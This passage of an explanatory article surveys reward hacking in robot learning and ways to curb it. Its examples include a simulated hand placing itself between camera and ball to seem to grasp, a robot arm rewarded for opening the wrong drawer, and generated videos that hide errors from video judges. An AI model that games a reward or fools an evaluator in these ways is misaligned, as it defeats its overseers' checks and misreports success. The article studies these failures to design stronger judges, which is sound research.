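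In Stop Rolling, however, a termination rule that ended the episode as soon as the sphere touched the red floor would achieve what the earlier repairs to the formula could not. The agent that lifts and drops the sphere would earn almost nothing beyond the reward for the sphere's first roll down the slope, while cornering the sphere before it reached the bottom would still earn full reward. The rule matches the task description more closely than the published formula does, because it treats reaching the bottom as a failure.

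However, it would make the task much harder to learn. On a 10-metre slope the sphere reaches the bottom in about 3 seconds, so most early episodes would end before the agent had done anything useful. Designers could start with a gentle slope and make it steeper as the agent improved.

### Robot control in 2026

Whether these exploits become a practical problem depends partly on what robots can do and how they learn to do it. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a family of Google DeepMind models that control a humanoid's whole body. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that, by DeepMind's own figures, the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. The article also reported that the models can direct a group of robots together and can be adapted to an unfamiliar robot in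 hours.

General-purpose language models have also improved at this. In Anthropic's tests, they mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Newer models were much better than older ones at adjusting their strategies and at turning camera images into suitable actions.

A language model that works through a trained controller can choose where the robot goes and what it picks up, but it has little control over individual joints. That should rule out exploits that need rapid twitching or precisely timed forces. The model can still have the robot stand in front of a ball or push an object into place, because neither needs such control.

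Many current robots learn from human demonstrations rather than by trial and error. The designer of the household tasks explains that a person operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and a model then learns to copy the recordings. A robot trained only this way has no reward to exploit and is unlikely to corner a ball unless somebody has shown it how. Reward hacking becomes possible when developers use rewards to improve the robot beyond its demonstrations, as Li and colleagues did with the robot that learned to push a can instead of picking it up.

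## Whether better sources of reward close the gap

Most of the exploits described so far earned their reward from a hand-written formula. The gap between reward and intent might shrink if a person, or a model trained on people's judgments, watched the behaviour and supplied the reward instead. One reason to expect this, according to Krakovna and colleagues, is that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome has happened than to specify it in advance. But a judge can be wrong, and an agent trained on its judgments will learn whatever behaviour the judge rewards by mistake.

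### A hand in front of a ball

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without a written reward. Their program shows a person two clips of the agent, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and the person picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give each timestep a reward, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

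e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the reward model assigns total rewards of 2 and 1 to two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. If the person prefers the second, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Meanwhile, the agent learns from the reward model's output by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its new behaviour provides new clips to compare.

This lets people teach behaviour that is hard to put into a formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a summary of the same work, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip, but it produced a less elegant flip. On eight standard simulated control tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents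 trained on the true reward.

OpenAI also describes a failure in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

The published account is very short, but the method suggests how this probably happened. Early in training the hand moves at random, and in some clips it overlaps the ball on the screen. The evaluator prefers these clips to ones where the hand is far away. The reward model learns to give overlap a high reward, and the agent learns to produce more of it. Overlap is much easier to achieve than a grasp, because the hand can be almost anywhere on the line between the camera and the ball, while a grasp requires the hand to be at the right distance from the camera and close its fingers around the ball.

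The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. They did not have to change the learning algorithm or write a formula for grasping.

More comparisons from the same camera would probably not have helped, because the evaluator would have kept making the same mistake. They do help when the reward model is wrong about what people prefer. Christiano and colleagues found such an error in the video game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. A person who saw those rallies could have marked them down, but nobody was still giving feedback. Designers may therefore need to improve what a human judge can see, but they may be able to correct a reward model just by collecting new comparisons of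 the agent's current behavior.

### Success classifiers on real robots

A real robot practises slowly, and its developers often care mainly about whether it finished the task. The developers can train a classifier, a small neural network that estimates the probability of success from camera images, and use its output as the reward.

In HIL-SERL, a well-known system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets into trouble. The robot learns from these corrections as well as from the reward. On several representative tasks, the success rate rose to 100% during training while the intervention rate fell to 0%.

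The most dangerous error for such a classifier is a false positive, which means rewarding a failed attempt. The usual remedy is for the person to notice the rewarded failure, add its images to the classifier's training data as an example of failure, and retrain the classifier. This is similar to collecting fresh comparisons, and it works only if someone notices the failure.

*EvoHIL* (2026) builds this correction into training, with two main safeguards. In the first, the classifier gives a reward only if its estimate stays above a high threshold for several frames in a row. This rule is good at removing brief errors but much weaker against a steady exploit, because errors in consecutive frames are not independent. If they were, and occurred in 2% of frames, five in a row would happen about three times in a billion. In practice, a gripper that seems to hold a plug in one frame will probably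 seem to hold it in the next, and a policy can learn to keep still in a position that fools the classifier.

The other safeguard is that an attempt counts as a failure in the classifier's training data unless a person explicitly confirms that it succeeded, even if the classifier rewarded it. Without this rule, the classifier could train on its own confident mistakes and become more confident in them. The drawback is that some real successes count as failures because the person confirmed them late or forgot to, so the classifier tends to underestimate success. *EvoHIL* accepts this bias because a false positive can end an episode early and distort what the robot learns from it.

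### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can also keep the formula and change how the agent interprets it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the formula as a clue to what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it. The formula is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wanted in situations that occurred there, and weak evidence for any others.

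Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training world has no lava, so the designer writes a formula that works well without considering it. The test world contains lava, which an agent that follows the formula literally has no reason to avoid. An agent that infers a range of possible intentions instead accounts for the possibility that lava is harmless or terrible. Agents that combined this inference with cautious planning avoided the lava, even when the formula had no term for it and they had to recognize unfamiliar terrain from raw observations.

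*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions ways to plan cautiously, including choosing the plan with the best worst case and comparing each state's reward with that of a reference point.

A made-up version of the sphere task illustrates the calculation. Suppose the designers chose between the published formula and a stricter one that also requires the agent not to be near the sphere. They may or may not mind the agent using its body as a wedge, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Cornering the sphere is worth 0.8 to them if they don't mind and 0 if they do. Throwing it up the slope repeatedly is worth 0.5 either way.

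Suppose also that the designers knew that the published formula would lead to cornering and the stricter one to throwing. The agent assumes that they chose a formula with probability proportional to e^(5 × value). The probability that they would choose the published formula is then

- if they don't mind wedging: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e^2.5) ≈ 0.82
- if they do mind: e⁰ / (e⁰ + e^2.5) ≈ 0.076

Since they chose the published formula, the probability that they don't mind is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.076), or about 0.92. Cornering has an expected value of about 0.73, so an agent that maximizes expected value should corner the sphere.

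But if the designers never thought of cornering, they would have expected both formulas to lead to throwing, so their choice is no evidence of whether they mind cornering. The probability stays at 0.5, the expected value of cornering falls to 0.4, and throwing is the better plan. An agent that considers only the worst case would throw the sphere in both situations, because it can never be certain that the designers don't mind cornering.

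The method makes the agent avoid plans that the designers may not have considered. This protects it from lava but also rules out many good solutions that nobody foresaw. In this example, the cautious agent throws the sphere for two minutes when it could have kept it still. The result also depends on what the agent assumes about which behaviours the designers had in mind.

### Rewards written by language models

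A language model can write a reward function as code and revise it far more often than a person would. Eureka, a system from 2023, does this in a loop. The model proposes several reward functions, the program trains an agent on each, and the model uses statistics about the best one to write improved versions. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different failures can produce similar statistics. If a robot throws a package to its destination when it should have pushed it, the statistics may show only that the package arrived.

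Their own system, Reward Design Agent, adds feedback from video. A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, splits the instruction into subtasks and evaluates recordings of the trained agent. It scores each subtask from 0 to 1, explains what went wrong, and revises both the subtasks and the reward code. The loop runs five times, with four or eight candidate rewards each time.

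In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. At one stage it leaned on the package with its torso and pushed it along that way. The model noticed that the hands were barely touching the package and added a term to the code:

two-handed contact = the smaller of left-hand contact and right-hand contact

It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by this term. If the left hand has a contact score of 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the humanoid gets a tenth of the reward for pushing. An average of the two scores would have given it half.

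Lee and colleagues compared the two systems on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 tasks that use a humanoid's whole body. The success rate comes from each simulator's own check of whether the goal was met. For the instruction score, the language model GPT-4.1 rated from videos how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Tasks | Measure | Reward Design Agent | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop | Following the instruction | 0.95 | 0.87 |
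| 12 tabletop | Success rate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 4 whole-body | Following the instruction | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 4 whole-body | Success rate | 0.42 | 0.52 |

On the tabletop tasks, both systems did better than the human-written rewards, which scored 0.68 for following instructions and 0.74 for success. On the whole-body tasks, Reward Design Agent followed instructions better than Eureka but succeeded less often. This may be partly because some of Eureka's successes came from methods such as throwing the package, which Reward Design Agent avoided. Another reason is that in the basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

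The video analysis seems to account for most of the improvement in following instructions. In a test on two of the tasks, adding it raised the score from 0.35 to 0.82, and splitting the instruction into subtasks added only 0.02. But GPT-5 guided the training and another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, scored the results, and no human ratings confirm the improvement. An error that both models share would raise the score without improving the behaviour.

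The package task also shows that a model can add requirements. The instruction Lee and colleagues quote for this task does not mention hands, although a similar one they give elsewhere does. A humanoid that pushes with its torso still stands behind the package, touches it and moves it to the goal. Favoring hands is sensible, since most people would imagine pushing a package that way, but it is still a guess about method, much like the guess that the designers of Stop Rolling would object to an agent using its body as a wedge.

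### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can supply the reward by watching the robot. Developers then don't need to write reward code for each task or read the exact positions of objects, which a real robot usually can't measure. Robometer, the model that rewarded a robot arm for opening the wrong drawer, works this way.

Luo and colleagues found that Robometer scored a randomly chosen success on that task above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was an arm opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures were arms that achieved very little, which are easy to recognize.

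These easy failures also explain why training made both outcomes more common. If an algorithm maximizes reward with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best new policy makes each kind of attempt more or less frequent in proportion to

e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to the drawer task with β = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and treats every attempt in a group as having the group's average score.

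| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Calculated share | Measured share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Robometer scored opening the correct drawer slightly higher than opening the wrong one, but it scored both far above attempts that achieved nothing. Training therefore replaced those attempts with ones that opened either drawer. A reward model can rank success highest and still reinforce a failure if that failure scores better than what the robot usually does.

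Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that developers can run before training. They record the initial policy, label its attempts, and check whether the unwanted outcome scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. The test needs a few hundred attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its prediction was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. In one of these, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. The test predicted that training would favour the decoy in only one of three arrangements. The share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

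They also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, the program moves every object not mentioned in the instruction back to where it started, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. In these images, an arm that opened the wrong drawer appears to have done nothing. When they ran policies trained this way on a real arm, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original images. The fix needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator in which the program can move objects back.

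Other visual judges have similar weaknesses. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. The best were quite good at comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and two others picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, while random choice would pick it less than half the time.

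The judges were much worse at following progress from moment to moment, and especially at noticing when it was lost. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, it caught 36% of the setbacks, and only a third of the setbacks it reported were real. When it saw the whole video in order, 74% of the setbacks it reported were real, but it caught only 24% of those that occurred. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf, and only five of nine judges lowered their scores.

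One reason is that most videos of robots show steady progress, so a model can score well by giving later images higher scores. A common test of these judges rewards this because it measures how closely the scores rise with time in successful videos. Liang and colleagues found that a program that bases its scores only on elapsed time gets a perfect result, better than any of the models.

Misplaced objects were the hardest failures to detect, because they look like progress unless the judge checks the instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (*Position*, 2026) attribute such errors to a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. They found that three leading reward models over-rewarded unsafe actions and shortcuts that only looked like success. Adding even a modest number of real failures to the training data brought the scores closer to human preferences.

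Placing the hand in front of the ball could also fool these models. None of the models that Liang and colleagues tested had a way to report that the images showed too little to judge. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the models that compared pairs of images still reported progress. Extra cameras helped when the model received each view separately: all five models that worked this way did better with three cameras than with one good view, even when the main camera's view was poor. It is also much harder for an agent to hide an object from three cameras than from one.

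The accuracy a judge needs depends on what developers use it for. If they only use it to choose the best of ten recorded attempts, an occasional false success does limited damage. But a robot trained on its scores will produce false successes more and more often once it finds them. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on selection first and using it to train a policy last.

### Wider exploration and stricter checks

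Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* that this problem grows as an agent explores more widely. They train world models, neural networks that generate a video of what would happen if a robot followed an instruction. The video is itself the simulation, so there is no separate simulator to check it against, and the reward depends entirely on how a judge interprets the images.

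Training world models with two existing video judges hardly improved the quality of the videos the models generated. The judges gave high scores to four kinds of bad video: those that hid physical errors behind blur or shadows, those that avoided errors by showing almost no movement, those that simplified the background, and those that broke the laws of physics while appearing to follow the instruction.

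Wider exploration could make this worse. Suppose one video in 10,000 fools the judge when the model stays close to what it already does, and one in 1,000 when it explores more widely. The chance that at least one of 1,000 videos fools the judge rises from about 10% to 63%. Once one does, training makes similar videos more common. Developers often limit exploration in response, but this also keeps the model from finding better videos.

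Li, Lin and colleagues strengthen the judge instead. A vision-language model first describes 32 frames of the video without access to the instruction, so that the instruction is less likely to bias the description. Separately, the model turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the description with the list, rechecks doubtful frames, and uses other programs to track movement and flag surprising physics.

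The final score combines task completion T, physical plausibility P and visual quality V, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

A clear and physically perfect video of a robot failing the task has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, and would still receive a reward of 0.30. A final rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the robot clearly failed or if the video does not show enough to judge whether it succeeded.

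This rule made the largest difference in their tests. They tested the judge with two language models on 60 clips that deserved no reward and 20 that showed real progress. Without the rule, the judge gave a positive reward to 48 of the 60 bad clips with one model and 51 with the other. With the rule, those numbers fell to 0 and 3, and the judge wrongly gave zero to at most 1 of the 20 good clips. The two existing judges had rewarded all 60 bad clips.

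These results probably overstate how well the system works. Li, Lin and colleagues developed it over 16 versions on the same clips they used to test it, and an automatic process, rather than people, labeled which clips were bad. The improvements in training were also smaller. On a test of questions about the content of the generated videos, three world models improved by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points.

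The paper's main argument also remains partly untested. With the stronger judge, wider exploration beat a narrower method by 1.6 points. But the paper does not report training with wide exploration and a weak judge, which should fail if the argument is right.

DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), an agent that acts in 3D video games, depends even more on a model's judgment. The language model Gemini proposes tasks for the agent and estimates a reward for each attempt, and later versions of the agent train on the results. This can provide far more practice than people could supervise. But an attempt that Gemini wrongly scores as a success can enter the training data as one, and if Gemini misinterprets a task, the reward may reflect the same error.

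### How each judge might score the sphere

Nobody has tried these sources of reward on Stop Rolling, so the table gives predictions. They assume that each judge works from the published description of the task, which is to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope.

| Source of reward | Lifting and dropping | Cornering with the body |
|---|---|---|
| Person who compares short clips | Low, if the clips show the landing | High |
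| Classifier that needs five successful timesteps in a row | Nothing | Nearly full reward |
| Cautious inference from the published formula | Some reward | Uncertain, because the designers might object to wedging |
| Code that a language model revises after watching videos | Low | High, unless the model adds a rule against using the body |
| Vision-language model that scores every moment | Too high, if it misses the setbacks | High |
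| Judge that gives zero for clear failure | Zero | High, or zero if the sphere had already reached the bottom |

Most of these reward sources would separate the two behaviours better than the published formula. The classifier's rule is especially effective here because a dropped sphere is in the air for only about four timesteps. It would be less effective against throwing, which can keep the sphere off the bottom floor for about 24 timesteps.

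But the judges that rely on images would bring a new weakness. When the agent pins the sphere against a wall, a camera further down the slope may show only the agent. If the sphere then slipped past and rolled out of view, the agent could stay in the corner and look just as successful. The published formula avoids this problem because the simulator always tracks which floor the sphere is touching. Designers could combine the two by giving a reward only when both the formula and the judge indicate success.

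None of these judges can settle whether the agent may use its body, since that depends on what the designers want.
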